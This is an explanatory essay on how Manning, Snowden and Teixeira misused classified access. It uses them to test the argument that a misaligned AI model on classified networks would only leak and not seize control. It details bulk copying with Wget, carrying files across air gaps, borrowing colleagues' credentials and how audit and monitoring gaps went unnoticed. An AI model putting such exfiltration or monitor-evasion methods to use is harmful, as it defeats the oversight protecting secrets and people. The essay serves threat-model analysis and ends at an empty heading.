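# What Manning, Snowden and Teixeira did with classified access, and what it suggests about AI models

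## Security clearances, classified networks and the argument from past insiders

Chelsea Manning, Edward Snowden and Jack Teixeira all had official access to secret US government information and passed large amounts of it to people who had no right to see it. Manning, an Army intelligence analyst, gave about 750,000 classified or sensitive documents to the publisher WikiLeaks in 2010. Snowden, a computer specialist working under contract for the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, gave journalists files on surveillance programmes in 2013. Teixeira, a 21-year-old in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, posted secrets about the war in Ukraine to a group chat on the platform Discord. The FBI arrested him in April 2023, and he later pleaded guilty. Most people were shocked that someone so young and so junior could reach such material, according to Michigan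 Public's *The latest saga of revealed U.S. secrets stirs memories of past legendary leaks*.

All three committed unauthorised disclosure, which means passing classified information to someone not entitled to it, such as the press, a foreign state or friends. None of them achieved seizure, meaning working control of a weapon or the ability to issue military orders that others carry out. This difference matters for AI because US agencies have begun to put AI models on classified networks, and past human insiders are one of the few guides to what a model might do there if it behaved badly. How useful they are as a guide depends on what access they had.

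### Clearances and need to know

A security clearance is an official decision that the government may trust a person with classified information up to a stated level. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Security Clearance Process* (2023), a clearance only makes someone eligible for access. To see a particular document, the person must also have signed a nondisclosure agreement and have a need to know, meaning that their duties require it.

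*Executive Order 13526* (Obama, 2009) defines three classification levels by the harm that officials could reasonably expect if the information got out: damage to national security for Confidential, serious damage for Secret, and exceptionally grave damage for Top Secret. Further restrictions apply to sensitive compartmented information, which covers intelligence sources and methods, and to special access programs, which cover particularly sensitive projects.

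The scale therefore grades only the danger that the wrong people read something. It does not cover the harm a person could do by altering a record or operating a machine. Someone with a Top Secret clearance may see more than someone with a Secret one, but the higher clearance gives them no more right to act.

People can apply for a security clearance only if an agency sponsors them. Investigators look into the applicant's background, and federal employees then decide the case under criteria that include loyalty, honesty, discretion and freedom from conflicting allegiances. Automated checks of public and government records continue afterwards. Every step depends on the applicant being a human with a past to investigate.

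### How many people hold clearances

The latest official count for the whole government is from 2019. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the clearance process, reported in its *Fiscal Year 2019 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* (2020) that 4,243,937 people were eligible for access to classified information on 1 October 2019. Of these, 2,949,756 were "in access", meaning an agency had briefed them into classified work. The other 1.3 million had passed the vetting but had no current need to see classified information. About 1.25 million of the people in access had Top Secret clearances, and contractors made up just over a million of the eligible total. Four years later, the Congressional Research Service still had no newer public count to cite.

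More recent figures are available for the Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, but they exclude four of its intelligence agencies, including the NSA. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* covers the period to June 2026 and shows steady growth both in people with access and in people who are only eligible. The council, which is in charge of vetting reform, attributes the growth to a hiring surge in the uniformed military and federal law enforcement. Using an earlier edition, the trade site ClearanceJobs reported that the department's eligible pool grew from roughly 4.6 million in fiscal year 2021 to 5.5 million in early fiscal 2026, while the number in access stayed between 2.2 and 2.4 million over the last several years.

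These numbers and the 2019 count should not be treated as a single trend, because the department's series includes people who have left but whose eligibility has not lapsed. That probably explains part of how one department can exceed the earlier total for the entire government. The underlying data are also poor. For *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, checked 28 statistics on the size of the cleared population at seven agencies, covering April to June 2024. It found 14 inaccurate and 10 incomplete, and nine of the inaccurate ones were off by half or more. ODNI asks each agency to enter its number of clearance holders in two separate fields, which should match, but they differed at five of the seven agencies.

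Manning, Snowden and Teixeira are a very small sample of the people with clearances. Several million Americans hold one, and roughly three million of them can open classified files. The number of clearances reached a recent peak of 5.1 million in 2013, the year of Snowden's disclosures, according to the Federation of American Scientists note *Security-Cleared Population Continues to Shrink*.

### The networks, and why some people can see so much of them

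Two classified computer networks matter most to the three cases. SIPRNet, the Secret Internet Protocol Router Network, is the US military's network for information classified up to Secret. It carries the bulk of the Defense Department's classified information, according to *JWICS/Related Articles*, a page on the wiki Citizendium. SIPRNet carries both documents and command systems. Koop (2015), who writes the weblog Electrospaces, lists a search service, an internal encyclopedia called Intellipedia, the Army's online portal, and the Global Command and Control System, which commanders use to follow forces and plan operations.

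JWICS, the Joint Worldwide Intelligence Communications System, is the network for Top Secret intelligence and dates back to the Gulf War. It was first intended for the intelligence agencies, according to the Department of War's *Intelligence Communications System Gets Tech Refresh*, but its reach has since widened considerably. Doug Cossa, chief information officer of the Defense Intelligence Agency, told a conference that more than a million users depended on it, Breaking Defense (2023) reported. In 2019, 1.25 million people had Top Secret access. The years differ, and a user account is not quite the same as a person, but it looks as though most Top Secret jobs come with a JWICS login, regardless of seniority. Part-time forces have access too. Bultman (2017), in *Intelligence communications systems migrate worldwide*, described the Air Force merging the Air National Guard's JWICS systems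 with its own.

Both networks are separated from the public internet by what is usually called an air gap, so anyone who wants to move data out must carry it or pass it through a controlled link. An air gap offers little protection against people who are authorized to use the network.

Analysts get wide access because their work consists of connecting reports that other people filed separately, and nobody can say in advance which reports will matter. An analyst who had to justify each document before opening it would miss most of the connections. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, official inquiries faulted US agencies for keeping information from one another, and the government pushed hard for wider sharing.

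System administrators, the technicians who maintain a network, get access to classified files because they have to back up, move, repair and restore them after a fault. On an ordinary system, this means being able to open the files, whatever their subject. Agencies can limit that power by encrypting the contents or requiring two administrators for sensitive steps, though this adds some expense and delay.

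The files a person's duties require can differ from the files the network lets them open. The need-to-know rule is based on each person's duties, but administrators usually set network permissions for whole groups of staff at once. Wherever those permissions are looser than the rule, a cleared insider, meaning a person with a clearance and authorised access who can misuse that access, can open files their duties don't require.

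### Reading, changing and commanding

"Access" covers three different powers, which a hospital can illustrate. A records clerk who can open any patient's chart has read access, the ability to see information. A dishonest clerk could do real harm by selling a politician's diagnosis to a newspaper. A pharmacist who can change the dose in the chart or reprogram the pump that delivers the drug has write access, the ability to change information or operate a system. A senior surgeon can tell a team to operate, and the team will do it because everyone in the room recognises the surgeon's right to decide. The military equivalent is command authority, the recognised right to give orders.

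A clerk who had memorised every chart in the building still could not start an operation. Knowledge alone does not give someone authority, because authority depends on other people's willingness to obey, and they consider who is giving the order.

These boundaries are not always firm, though. A pharmacist who secretly alters a chart can get a nurse to give the wrong drug without giving an order, because the nurse trusts the chart. Write access to information that other people act on can therefore have some of the effects of command, as long as nobody checks. The same could in principle happen on a military network wherever staff act on what they see on a screen, so it matters whether an insider can change files or only read them.

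### The argument from the three cases

The case for expecting limited harm from an AI model runs as follows:

1. Manning, Snowden and Teixeira each had broad access to classified networks, and months in which to use it.
2. The harm that each of them did came through disclosure, and none of them achieved seizure.
3. Government agencies are giving AI models comparable access.
4. So a model's harm would probably be limited in the same way.

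The harm would come from misaligned behaviour, meaning conduct by a model that its developer or user did not intend. This is easiest to picture in an agent, an AI model that can use tools and take a series of actions instead of only answering questions. Even a model without tools can put a secret into the wrong reply, and an agent could also send it somewhere.

The argument is appealing because, unlike much discussion of AI risk, it rests on events that have happened, and because the people involved had already got past the guards and the vetting. But its conclusion is an estimate, since the next case could go differently even if all of the history is true. The argument therefore depends largely on how well wording used about people applies to models.

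"Limited" describes the kind of harm, not the amount. Officials mark a document Top Secret because they expect disclosure alone to cause exceptionally grave damage. A person could accept the whole argument and still expect a leak by a model to be extremely harmful.

"Comparable" is an imprecise description of a model's access. If an agency lets a model search the same folders as an analyst, the two have comparable read access. If the agency also lets the model edit records, send messages or run other software, the model has write access as well, and its position is closer to a system administrator's. Comparable access also doesn't imply comparable vetting, since a model has no upbringing, finances or former neighbours for investigators to ask about.

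To use the three cases to forecast how models will behave, one also has to know why none of the three insiders took control of a weapon. Something may have stopped them, or they may never have wanted to. Locks, procedures and sceptical colleagues might hold back a model much as they would a person. But a lack of interest in weapons belongs to the particular person, and another insider, human or not, need not share it.

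### Three people as a reference class

The argument from past insiders depends on a reference class, a set of past cases used to estimate what will happen in a new one. To price a policy for a nineteen-year-old new driver, for example, an insurer looks up how often similar drivers have crashed. But the driver belongs to several groups with different crash rates, such as all drivers, all nineteen-year-olds and perhaps all nineteen-year-olds with fast cars, and the insurer cannot determine from the rates alone which group to use. Manning, Snowden and Teixeira form a reference class with three members. Whether it is a useful guide to AI models depends on two questions.

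Manning, Snowden and Teixeira may not be representative of insiders. People remember them as leakers, so anyone who starts from their cases has already selected for disclosure. *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks*, a 2015 article by Shaw and Sellers in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, uses a broader definition of the problem from the Defense Department, under which an insider may do harm through disclosure, data modification, espionage, terrorism or physical attack. Its list of recent cases includes Manning and Snowden, but also Aldrich Ames and Robert Hanssen, who spied for Moscow, and Nidal Hasan and Aaron Alexis, who shot people at the military sites where they worked. A forecast based on that longer list may differ from one based on these three, by an amount that depends on how common each kind of case is and how far each insider got.

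The argument from past insiders also depends on whether a model is enough like them. Manning, Snowden and Teixeira each read at human speed, knew some subjects and not others, and could be in only one place at a time. They could also handle physical objects and walk out of a building. A model differs on all of these points, and some of the differences make it a greater risk than a person while others make it a smaller one.

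The argument from Manning, Snowden and Teixeira could fail in two separate ways. The three may be unrepresentative of insiders, in which case the argument misjudges the next human insider as well as the model, and adding more cases would fix it. But more human cases would not help if models differ from people in the ways that limited the harm to disclosure.

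## The court-martial record: what Manning copied and how

Manning's case has an unusually full public record, because she described her actions in court and investigators testified about what they found on her computers. On 28 February 2013 she pleaded guilty to ten of the 22 counts against her, nine of them in reduced form. She also read a long statement to the military judge, Colonel Denise Lind. The journalist Alexa O'Brien (2013) published the statement in *Transcript*. The trial papers call her Bradley Manning, the name she used until August 2013.

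### An analyst's access

Manning deployed to Forward Operating Base Hammer in Iraq in October 2009 as an intelligence analyst with a brigade of the 10th Mountain Division. A second *Transcript*, edited by O'Brien, records her team leader, Jihrleah Showman, describing the work at a pretrial hearing. Manning covered Shia groups. The analysts combed through reports from human sources, kept a targeting folder on every person who came to their attention, and prepared whatever officers wanted in order to give the brigade commander a better picture of the enemy.

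Much of this material came from the Combined Information Data Network Exchange, a pair of databases that held field reports from Iraq and Afghanistan. The most common type was the "significant activity" report, a short entry that a unit files after a roadside bomb, a firefight or another event. Manning said she had unlimited access to both databases. The Army had planned to send her brigade to Afghanistan but then switched it to Iraq, so it is hard to see why she still needed the Afghan database for her work.

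She could also read US diplomats' cables. Courthouse News reported from the trial that the State Department shared many of them over SIPRNet through a database called Net-Centric Diplomacy, which grew out of a post-2001 programme to get diplomatic information to soldiers. Fuller (2013) reports in *Content, access, and value of the State Department cables*, written for Manning's supporters, that the department's former chief technology officer, Charlie Wisecarver, testified that anyone on SIPRNet could open the database and that nothing stopped them from downloading cables. In late December 2009 a captain in Manning's section emailed the analysts a link and told them to use the cables in their work.

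Manning knew the rules. She had signed two nondisclosure agreements in 2008, and that June she made a slide show warning soldiers against posting sensitive information on the internet, according to the Army appeals court's opinion in *United States, Appellee v. Private First Class Bradley E. Manning* (FindLaw).

### From backup disc to WikiLeaks

The brigade's laptops crashed often and its SIPRNet connection was slow and unreliable. Manning had learned in training to back up her work, and she used rewritable discs for large datasets. She labelled the discs and kept them in the conference room of the secure workspace. At first she saved only reports from around the brigade's own area. Late in December she decided it would be easier to save everything.

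The database let Manning export one month of reports at a time while she did other tasks. The two tables ran from January 2004 to December 2009, which would mean 72 exports per table, and each table took her about a week. She then used a free compression program to fit both on a single disc. She said she hid none of this and intended the disc for anyone in the section who lost the connection.

On 8 January 2010 Manning put the disc in her cargo pocket, carried it to her living quarters at the end of her shift and copied it to her own laptop, which was enough to get the data across the air gap. She returned the disc to the conference room at the start of her next shift. The Army had disabled the USB ports on both of her work computers but left disc-burning software on them, Army investigator David Shaver testified at the hearing on 19 December 2011 (O'Brien, *Transcript*). Manning later wrote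 in an online chat that soldiers carried music and films in and out on discs all the time.

She moved the reports to her camera's memory card and flew home on leave on 23 January. She tried newspapers first. She spoke for about five minutes to a woman at the *Washington Post*, who she felt did not take her seriously, and left a message at the *New York Times* that nobody returned. She considered visiting *Politico*'s offices, but a blizzard kept her indoors. On 3 February, at her aunt's house in Maryland, she uploaded both tables through the WikiLeaks website using Tor, a network that conceals a user's location.

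Manning made smaller disclosures after she returned to Iraq. On 15 February she sent WikiLeaks a cable about Iceland's banking dispute with Britain and the Netherlands, which it published within hours. About six days later she sent a video of a 2007 helicopter attack in Baghdad that killed two Reuters employees. Showman had found the video on a shared drive, and several people in the section had watched it and argued about it.

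### The Guantanamo files and the cables

Manning copied the next two large collections with Wget, a free program that automatically downloads a list of files. She downloaded the program on an unclassified computer and moved it to her SIPRNet machine on a disc. Wget needed no administrator privileges, according to O'Brien's *Summary of the Trial Session on June 10, 2013*.

On 7 March she gave Wget a list of links to assessments of detainees at Guantanamo Bay, and it downloaded more than 700. She uploaded them the next day, along with an Army counterintelligence report about WikiLeaks. On 22 March she copied two documents from an intelligence agency.

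The cables came last and took longest to copy. Wget ran in the background from 28 March to 9 April while Manning did her job. She took the disc to her quarters on 10 April, compressed the cables and uploaded them. At about the same time she sent the Army's investigation of an airstrike in Farah province, Afghanistan, which had reportedly killed 100 or more civilians.

Investigators could partly reconstruct how Manning downloaded the cables. Shaver found a spreadsheet on one of her work computers that listed about 10,000 cable numbers, each beside the command that would download that cable. His testimony, compiled in *Witness* (O'Brien, 2011), also covered records of traffic between Manning's computers and other SIPRNet servers. The traffic peaked on 28 and 30 March and on 8 and 9 April, which fits the dates she gave.

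### How fast she copied

The U.S. Army's *Charge Sheet* (2011) put the number of cables at more than 250,000. Over 13 days, that is about 19,000 a day, or one every four and a half seconds around the clock, far more than Manning could read.

The pace was uneven, and Shaver counted more than 149,000 connections to the cable server on a single day. Lind asked him whether a person could make that many without software. "Maybe if they were really dedicated, ma'am," he answered. Doing it by hand would have taken nearly two clicks a second for 24 hours. But connections are a poor measure of how many documents were copied, because the logs held around 800,000 for March to May, roughly three for every cable, and Shaver agreed under defence questioning that the 149,000 could include failed attempts.

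Manning did not need Wget to copy on this scale. Shaver counted about 400,000 reports in the Iraq file, so if that table took a week, Manning copied some 57,000 reports a day with the database's own export function. Because ordinary software did the copying, Manning's reading speed did not limit the size of the disclosure.

Manning's reading speed limited how much she knew about what she was releasing. She said she read nearly every cable on Iraq, along with others that interested her. For the rest, she relied on the SIPDIS label, which marked a cable as suitable for wide distribution on SIPRNet. She admitted that the cables were the only documents she was not absolutely certain were harmless to the United States.

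### How the Army found out

On 20 May 2010 Manning began chatting online with Adrian Lamo, a computer hacker, and told him what she had done. Lamo reported her on 25 May, 137 days after she took the war reports out of the secure workspace, and the Army detained her within days.

During those months WikiLeaks published the Iceland cable, the counterintelligence report and the helicopter video, but nobody traced them to Manning. When one of her supervisors, Captain Casey Fulton, doubted that the published video was genuine, Manning emailed her a link to the copy on the unit's shared drive so she could compare the two.

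The networks had been recording her activity throughout. Someone at one of her computers ran over 100 searches for "WikiLeaks" on the classified search service between December and early March. A CIA website on SIPRNet logged her visits under her own user name, but a contractor pulled those logs only on request, in about May 2010, according to *Stipulation of Expected Testimony, Ms. Cathryn Strobl* (2013). (A stipulation of this kind is testimony that both sides agree a witness would have given.)

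The State Department's server logs were even less useful. Staff looked at them about once a quarter, typically to count the organisations using the service, according to *Stipulation of Expected Testimony, Mr. Albert Janek* (2013). The 2010 logs that Army agents collected on 15 June began on 30 April, three weeks after Manning had finished the main download. Shaver testified that a server problem had made the earlier ones unavailable. The department's firewall could not have raised an alarm about her either, because it checked only whether a computer had permission to connect, and hers did.

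Before the deployment, Showman told a senior sergeant that Manning was a threat to herself and others and should not go to Iraq or work with classified material. In December 2009, around the time the copying began, Manning overturned a table and, Showman believed, was about to reach for a rifle when a colleague pulled her away. Manning kept her access until 8 May 2010, when the brigade removed her from the secure workspace for punching Showman in the face. Manning could still use the unclassified network, and about five days later she copied some 74,000 military email addresses from it. Prosecutors offered no evidence that she passed them on.

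### Charges, verdict and sentence

Lind tried the case without a jury and gave her verdict on 30 July 2013. She convicted Manning on 20 of the 22 counts, some in reduced form, and acquitted her of the other two, according to the U.S. Army Military District of Washington's *Verdict Announced in United States vs. Pfc. Bradley E. Manning* (2013).

The more serious acquittal was on aiding the enemy, which required prosecutors to show that Manning knowingly gave intelligence to the enemy indirectly, through WikiLeaks. Lind did convict her of wantonly causing intelligence to be published on the internet, knowing that the enemy could read it there, but that knowledge falls short of knowingly giving it to them.

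The other acquittal concerned a video connected with the Farah airstrike. Prosecutors said Manning leaked it as early as 1 November 2009, weeks after she reached Iraq. She admitted sending airstrike videos but said she did so in the spring. Courthouse News reported that Lind found Manning guilty of only the lesser offence Manning had admitted over the helicopter video, because the footage did not count as national defence information.

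Of the other convictions, six were under the Espionage Act, five were for stealing government records and one was for computer fraud. The fraud conviction was the most disputed, because it required Manning to have exceeded her authorised access, and she had permission to open the cable database. The digital rights group EFF objected that she had not broken into anything and had only breached a rule against unauthorised software, which commanders rarely enforced. Lind and the appeals court held that the method of access was decisive, because Wget bypassed the database's web page and contacted the server directly. The appeals judges added that the case would have been different if Manning had clicked through to each cable by hand.

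The convictions carried a maximum sentence of 136 years, which Lind later cut to 90. She sentenced Manning to 35 years and a dishonourable discharge. On 17 January 2017 President Obama commuted the prison term to time served plus 120 days, which set Manning's release for that May, almost seven years after her arrest.

### What she could change or command

Manning's theft convictions were for making copies, and none of the 22 counts alleged that she altered a record, gave an order or operated a weapon. Her lawyers argued that the government had lost nothing because the originals never left its possession. The appeals court replied that the government had lost exclusive use of them.

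She did have some write access. Analysts added information to targeting folders on the shared drives, and officers used the analysts' work to understand whom they were fighting. A false entry might have influenced a raid. There is no sign that Manning ever tried to make one, so we don't know whether a colleague would have caught it. She had less scope to alter the war reports. Units wrote them, and each headquarters up the chain could add to or correct them before the corps, the highest level involved, made them final. Manning described downloading and analysing finished reports, not editing them.

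She had no command authority. In early March, the brigade asked her to look into the Iraqi Federal Police's detention of 15 people for printing "anti-Iraqi" literature. An interpreter translated the pamphlet for her, and she concluded that it was a scholarly critique of corruption under Prime Minister Nouri al-Maliki. She reported this to the officer in charge, who told her to drop it and to help the police find more print shops. She believed the detainees would probably face torture. Unable to change the decision, she sent the file to WikiLeaks, which chose not to publish it.

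The appeals court found that in March Manning asked Julian Assange, the leader of WikiLeaks, how to get past SIPRNet's security so that she could browse it anonymously. Lind convicted her of attempting to bypass security mechanisms. The request was the closest she came to seeking more power over the network, but anonymity would have made her harder to trace without giving her any authority over other soldiers. She did not need to defeat any safeguard to reach the cables, and *Stipulation of Expected Testimony, Mr. Gerald Mundy* (2013) records that there was no evidence she used tools against the State Department's firewall.

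### How far to trust her account

Manning's statement is the only source for much of this story, including the calls to newspapers and everything about her motives. She gave it to support a guilty plea while contesting more serious charges, so she had good reason to admit the acts and play down her intent. In O'Brien's *Transcript* of the plea hearing, Lind told her that the prosecution could not use the statement to prove those more serious charges, so the convictions that went beyond her plea rest on other evidence.

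That evidence supports her account of the main events. At her aunt's house, investigators recovered a memory card containing both war-report tables, in files dated 5 and 8 January 2010. They also found her chats with Lamo on her laptop. Some of the computer evidence was weaker. Shaver recovered over 100,000 deleted cables from one of her two work machines but could not link them to her user profile, and she shared both machines with another analyst. Shaver had not examined the other computers in the workspace.

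The appeals court wrote that a corrupted file had prevented Manning from uploading all of the cables. Manning said the corruption affected only a later update, covering March and April 2010. She was probably right, because WikiLeaks published 251,287 cables and the damaged file Shaver found held only about 10,000.

Her account of her intentions is harder to accept. She said she copied the war reports only as a backup, and that when she took them to her quarters on 8 January she planned to decide later what to do with them. But she was already researching WikiLeaks by early December. The memory card also held a note to whoever received the reports, advising how long to wait before releasing them and how to protect the source. Manning said she wrote it while preparing to approach the *Washington Post*, which she did on leave in late January. Shaver testified that the file was dated 9 January,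 the day after she carried the disc out.

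## The Snowden inquiries: what an administrator could reach

WikiLeaks began publishing Manning's files in bulk in July 2010. By the time Edward Snowden started copying files two years later, the US government had ordered controls meant to prevent another such leak, but several were not yet in place at the NSA site in Hawaii where he worked.

### The controls ordered after Manning

The Pentagon dealt first with removable media, the discs and drives that can carry data across an air gap. In their *Joint Statement for the Record*, senior officials Takai and Ferguson (2011) told a Senate committee that the department had disabled writing to such media on all but about 12 percent of its SIPRNet machines. Units still needed to write to media on the rest for operations, and did so under strict controls, such as requiring two people for a transfer. The department also planned to give some 500,000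 SIPRNet users a smart card by the end of 2012 so that each request for data could be tied to one person, which investigators had struggled to do with the computers Manning shared.

Takai and Ferguson acknowledged that the cards might keep a financial analyst out of intelligence files, but that a general intelligence analyst would still need access to enormous amounts of data.

In October 2011 President Obama extended the effort to every agency that used classified networks, and to their contractors. His order, *Executive Order 13587* (2011), required each agency to run a programme for detecting insider threats. It gave a task force one year to issue binding minimum standards, and made the secretary of defense and the NSA's director jointly responsible for technical safeguards. Agencies had already cut the number of people allowed to use removable media, according to the White House's *Safeguarding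 the U.S. Government's Classified Information and Networks*. Officials could report only that planning had begun for auditing, which means recording and checking what users do.

The Pentagon's limits on removable media covered SIPRNet, the Secret network, but Snowden took files from JWICS and from NSANet, the NSA's internal network. Some NSA computers still had usable USB ports in June 2013, according to NPR's *Officials* (2013). The minimum standards were due in October 2012, almost three months after Snowden began. Officials told Reuters that the NSA had not installed the newest anti-leak software in Hawaii because the site lacked the bandwidth to run it properly, in a story TIME carried as *NSA Didn’t Have Latest Anti-Leak Software Installed at Snowden Site*. James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, later acknowledged that the Hawaii station was less secure than NSA headquarters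 in Maryland, according to MPR News' *NSA* (2014).

The delay was odd at the NSA because its director shared responsibility for the safeguards and its engineers had written one of the monitoring tools that the Pentagon was about to test on SIPRNet in 2011.

### A contractor with a clean record

The fullest official account of the case is the House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016), released with heavy redactions after a two-year inquiry. No court has tested its findings. DW's *Snowden* reported that Snowden faces charges of espionage and theft of government property, but he has been in Russia since June 2013 and has never stood trial.

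Snowden got his Top Secret clearance in 2005 through a job at the reception desk of a University of Maryland research centre. He joined the CIA in 2006 as an entry-level computer technician and clashed repeatedly with his supervisors. In 2009 he moved to a contractor that ran computer systems for the NSA and was soon bought by Dell.

The NSA's vetting missed Snowden's trouble at the CIA through an accident of timing. NSA security staff looked him up in the agencies' shared clearance database on 31 March 2009 and found nothing against him. The CIA updated his entry on 20 April, after the NSA had approved him, and the NSA did not look again. When Dell tried to place him on CIA systems the next year, the CIA refused him access because of the updated entry, but his NSA career continued. Investigators who renewed his background check in 2011 never spoke to his CIA supervisors and obtained character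 references only from his mother and his girlfriend.

At the end of March 2012, Snowden moved to Hawaii to work as a system administrator, still employed by Dell. He worked in an underground complex built to assemble aircraft in the Second World War. Part of his job was to move large numbers of files between servers so that other staff could use them.

### What he could open

Snowden needed no special privileges to get much of what he took. Officials told NPR that the documents he leaked had all been in a shared area of the NSA's internal website, where analysts read and discussed them. Anyone with a Top Secret clearance and approval for compartmented intelligence could open that area. This openness came from the push for wider sharing after September 2001.

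As an administrator, Snowden had a reason to be in the shared area, because he was responsible for finding especially sensitive documents there and moving them somewhere safer. Colleagues saw him doing this, and one official told NPR that he "wasn't that clever" and had simply done his job. His supervisors didn't notice that he was also making copies.

According to the House Intelligence Committee, Snowden began mass downloading on 12 July 2012. He used Wget, which Manning had also used, and a similar tool. Manning had to bring Wget in on a disc, but NSA administrators already had both tools on their networks for legitimate work. The committee found that none of Snowden's methods for gathering files required advanced computer skills. Clapper, however, had told senators that Snowden was highly skilled and good at "staying below the radar". The committee's detailed findings fit the account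 given to NPR better than they fit Clapper's.

Snowden then went beyond the shared area, using his administrator's privileges to search other NSA employees' personal network drives and copy whatever interested him. Some of these drives belonged to people deciding whether to give him a job he had applied for, and he searched them for files about hiring and promotion. The need-to-know rule prohibited all of this, but the network did not block it.

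Snowden could not reach some files even as an administrator, so he turned to his colleagues. The committee says he asked several of them for their security credentials and obtained them by misleading means. One of these colleagues later lost his clearance and resigned. WNYC's *Snowden Reportedly Used Others' Login Info To Get Secret Data* cites a Reuters report that the NSA had removed "a handful" of employees from their assignments for giving him login details. The Week's *Why it was easy for Edward Snowden to impersonate top NSA officials* reports that intelligence sources told NBC News he had impersonated the electronic identities of top officials, but the released parts of the House report describe only the borrowed credentials.

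It is not clear how much of the material Snowden took came by each route. If the officials NPR cited were right, an ordinary analyst with the same clearance could have obtained nearly everything that became public. In that case, Snowden's administrator rights mattered mainly because they gave him cover and let him collect the wider set of documents that journalists never published.

### Why nobody stopped him

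In 2012 another administrator noticed that Snowden's personal drive held far more data than most people's and asked what he was doing. Snowden said he was downloading software patches, which was a normal part of his work, and that seems to have settled the matter.

The NSA's monitoring failed for much the same reason. The agency recorded what people did at ordinary workstations, and its security staff would have received an alert if Snowden had tried to take data off the network from one of them. He knew this, and found a gap in how the Hawaii office had set up some of its computers. The committee saw no evidence that the NSA knew of the gap. His large transfers inside the network raised no alarm either, because moving large amounts of data was his job.

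This makes it doubtful that the missing anti-leak software alone would have caught him. Such software detects unusual behaviour, so it works best when someone departs from their normal routine. The committee had more confidence in simpler measures, such as flagging the misuse of automatic downloaders and requiring a second person for any transfer to removable media. It believed these would have greatly reduced what he took or stopped him.

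### A new employer, then Hong Kong

In December 2012 Snowden wrote to the journalist Glenn Greenwald under the name Cincinnatus, asking for a way to send him documents securely. He contacted the filmmaker Laura Poitras in January. In late March 2013 he left Dell for another contractor, Booz Allen Hamilton, to work as an analyst at the NSA's threat operations centre.

The committee says Snowden's new job was to study foreign hackers and networks to help protect US military systems. But officials quoted in Dark Reading's *Snowden's Real Job* said that his title, infrastructure analyst, meant someone who looks for new ways to hack into foreign networks. The job gave him access to more documents, and he took many of them. His new desk did not have the kind of computer he had been using to get files out, so he drove 20 minutes back to his old building after hours. His new job did not require those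 visits, but nobody appears to have questioned them.

On 15 May Snowden told his supervisor that he needed two weeks of unpaid leave for medical treatment. Four days later he flew to Hong Kong. His leave ended on 31 May, and Booz Allen started looking for him the following Monday. It reported him to the NSA's security office on 5 June, the day *The Guardian* published Greenwald's first story. His absence from work prompted the report, which came 328 days after the mass downloading began.

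### How many documents

Published figures for Snowden's documents range from under 1,500 to 1.5 million, largely because they count different things.

There is no public count of everything Snowden could reach. Michael Flynn, who ran the Defense Intelligence Agency at the time, said "we assume that he took" all of it, in a remark the journalist Barton Gellman quotes in The Century Foundation's *House Intelligence Committee's Terrible, Horrible, Bad Snowden Report*. That was a sensible assumption for officials planning for the worst, but it is not evidence of what Snowden took.

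Keith Alexander, who led the NSA until 2014, said in an interview quoted in The Intercept's *Keith Alexander Unplugged* (2014) that nobody really knew what Snowden had taken. The agency could accurately count only the documents Snowden had "touched" and might have downloaded, which came to more than a million.

The figure of 1.5 million dates back at least to December 2013, when Rick Ledgett, who led the NSA's task force on the leaks, said on television that Snowden had taken more than 1.5 million documents, as SecurityWeek reported. The House Intelligence Committee used the figure inconsistently. Its summary says he removed "more than 1.5 million" documents, while a later passage gives "nearly 1.5 million" and attributes the number to an assessment by the intelligence agencies. The committee called the number an estimate when it announced the report's release. The total excludes 374,000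 blank documents that Snowden downloaded from an Army message system. Those downloads suggest that he was copying in bulk without checking what he got.

Gellman objects that the most senior intelligence officers had repeatedly admitted they could only guess at the number. He has a point, but the committee finished its work two years after Alexander's interview and could draw on later NSA papers. Redactions hide most of that evidence. The 1.5 million figure is best treated as the government's estimate of what Snowden copied, which outsiders cannot check.

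Journalists received a much smaller set, which Alexander estimated at between 50,000 and 200,000 documents, according to iTnews' *Snowden leaked 200,000 NSA documents*. Snowden says he has never shared the full collection with anyone. Officials assessing the damage divided the files into three tiers: those already in the media, those he probably collected along with them and that journalists likely have, and the rest. By August 2016, news outlets had published or mentioned fewer than 1,500 of the 1.5 million documents.

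Comparisons with Manning therefore depend on which count of Snowden's documents is used. If the committee is right, he copied about twice as many documents as she gave WikiLeaks, but by Alexander's figures he handed over at most a little more than a quarter as many. The committee thought Snowden probably did not know everything he had taken. Manning did not know everything in the cables she took either.

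Whether any of the remaining files reached a foreign government is disputed. The committee says Snowden has had contact with Russian intelligence services since he arrived in Moscow, and it cites a Russian parliamentarian who said Snowden "did share intelligence". The Intercept reported that Snowden denies the contact and says the parliamentarian was only speculating. The committee wrote that it was not clear which documents a foreign government held.

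### How far to trust the committee

The House Intelligence Committee interviewed neither Snowden nor his colleagues. Its *Executive Summary of Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016) explains that the committee did not want to disturb a future prosecution. Its staff visited Hawaii, requested hundreds of documents and spoke to officials who had read reports of interviews with his colleagues. The colleagues' descriptions of him as arrogant or "squirrelly" therefore reached the committee at third hand.

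Members of both parties endorsed the result, and its tone is hostile. In the summary, the committee called Snowden "a serial exaggerator and fabricator". Gellman, one of four journalists to whom Snowden gave archives of documents, called four of the six supporting examples egregiously false. One was that Snowden never obtained the equivalent of a high school diploma. Gellman said he had seen the state's record of the test, which Snowden passed with 3550 points when he needed 2250. In a footnote to the full report, released three months after the summary, the committee acknowledged that an associate of Snowden's claimed to have seen such records. Gellman accepted without argument another of the six examples, that Snowden had lied about needing medical leave.

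Snowden dismissed the complete report as full of "obvious falsehoods". He conceded that he might have been a pain to work with, but said the committee had established nothing worse.

The evidence favours the committee over Snowden on whether Clapper's testimony prompted the leak. Snowden has said his breaking point came in March 2013, when Clapper gave Congress misleading testimony about surveillance. According to the NSA's timeline, he was downloading in bulk eight months earlier. Greenwald's book dates Snowden's first message to him to December 2012, so Snowden was already trying to pass documents to the press before Clapper testified. The committee's preferred explanation, a quarrel with managers shortly before the downloading began, is based on little more than the order of events.

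Gellman's essay focuses on Snowden's life story, the number of documents and the damage, and does not dispute the account of how Snowden searched colleagues' drives or used their credentials. NPR's 2013 reporting agrees with the committee that his job gave him cover. But both accounts ultimately come from the NSA, which had reason to blame one dishonest contractor, but also to play down how easy it had been for him.

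### Whether he could have altered or disabled systems

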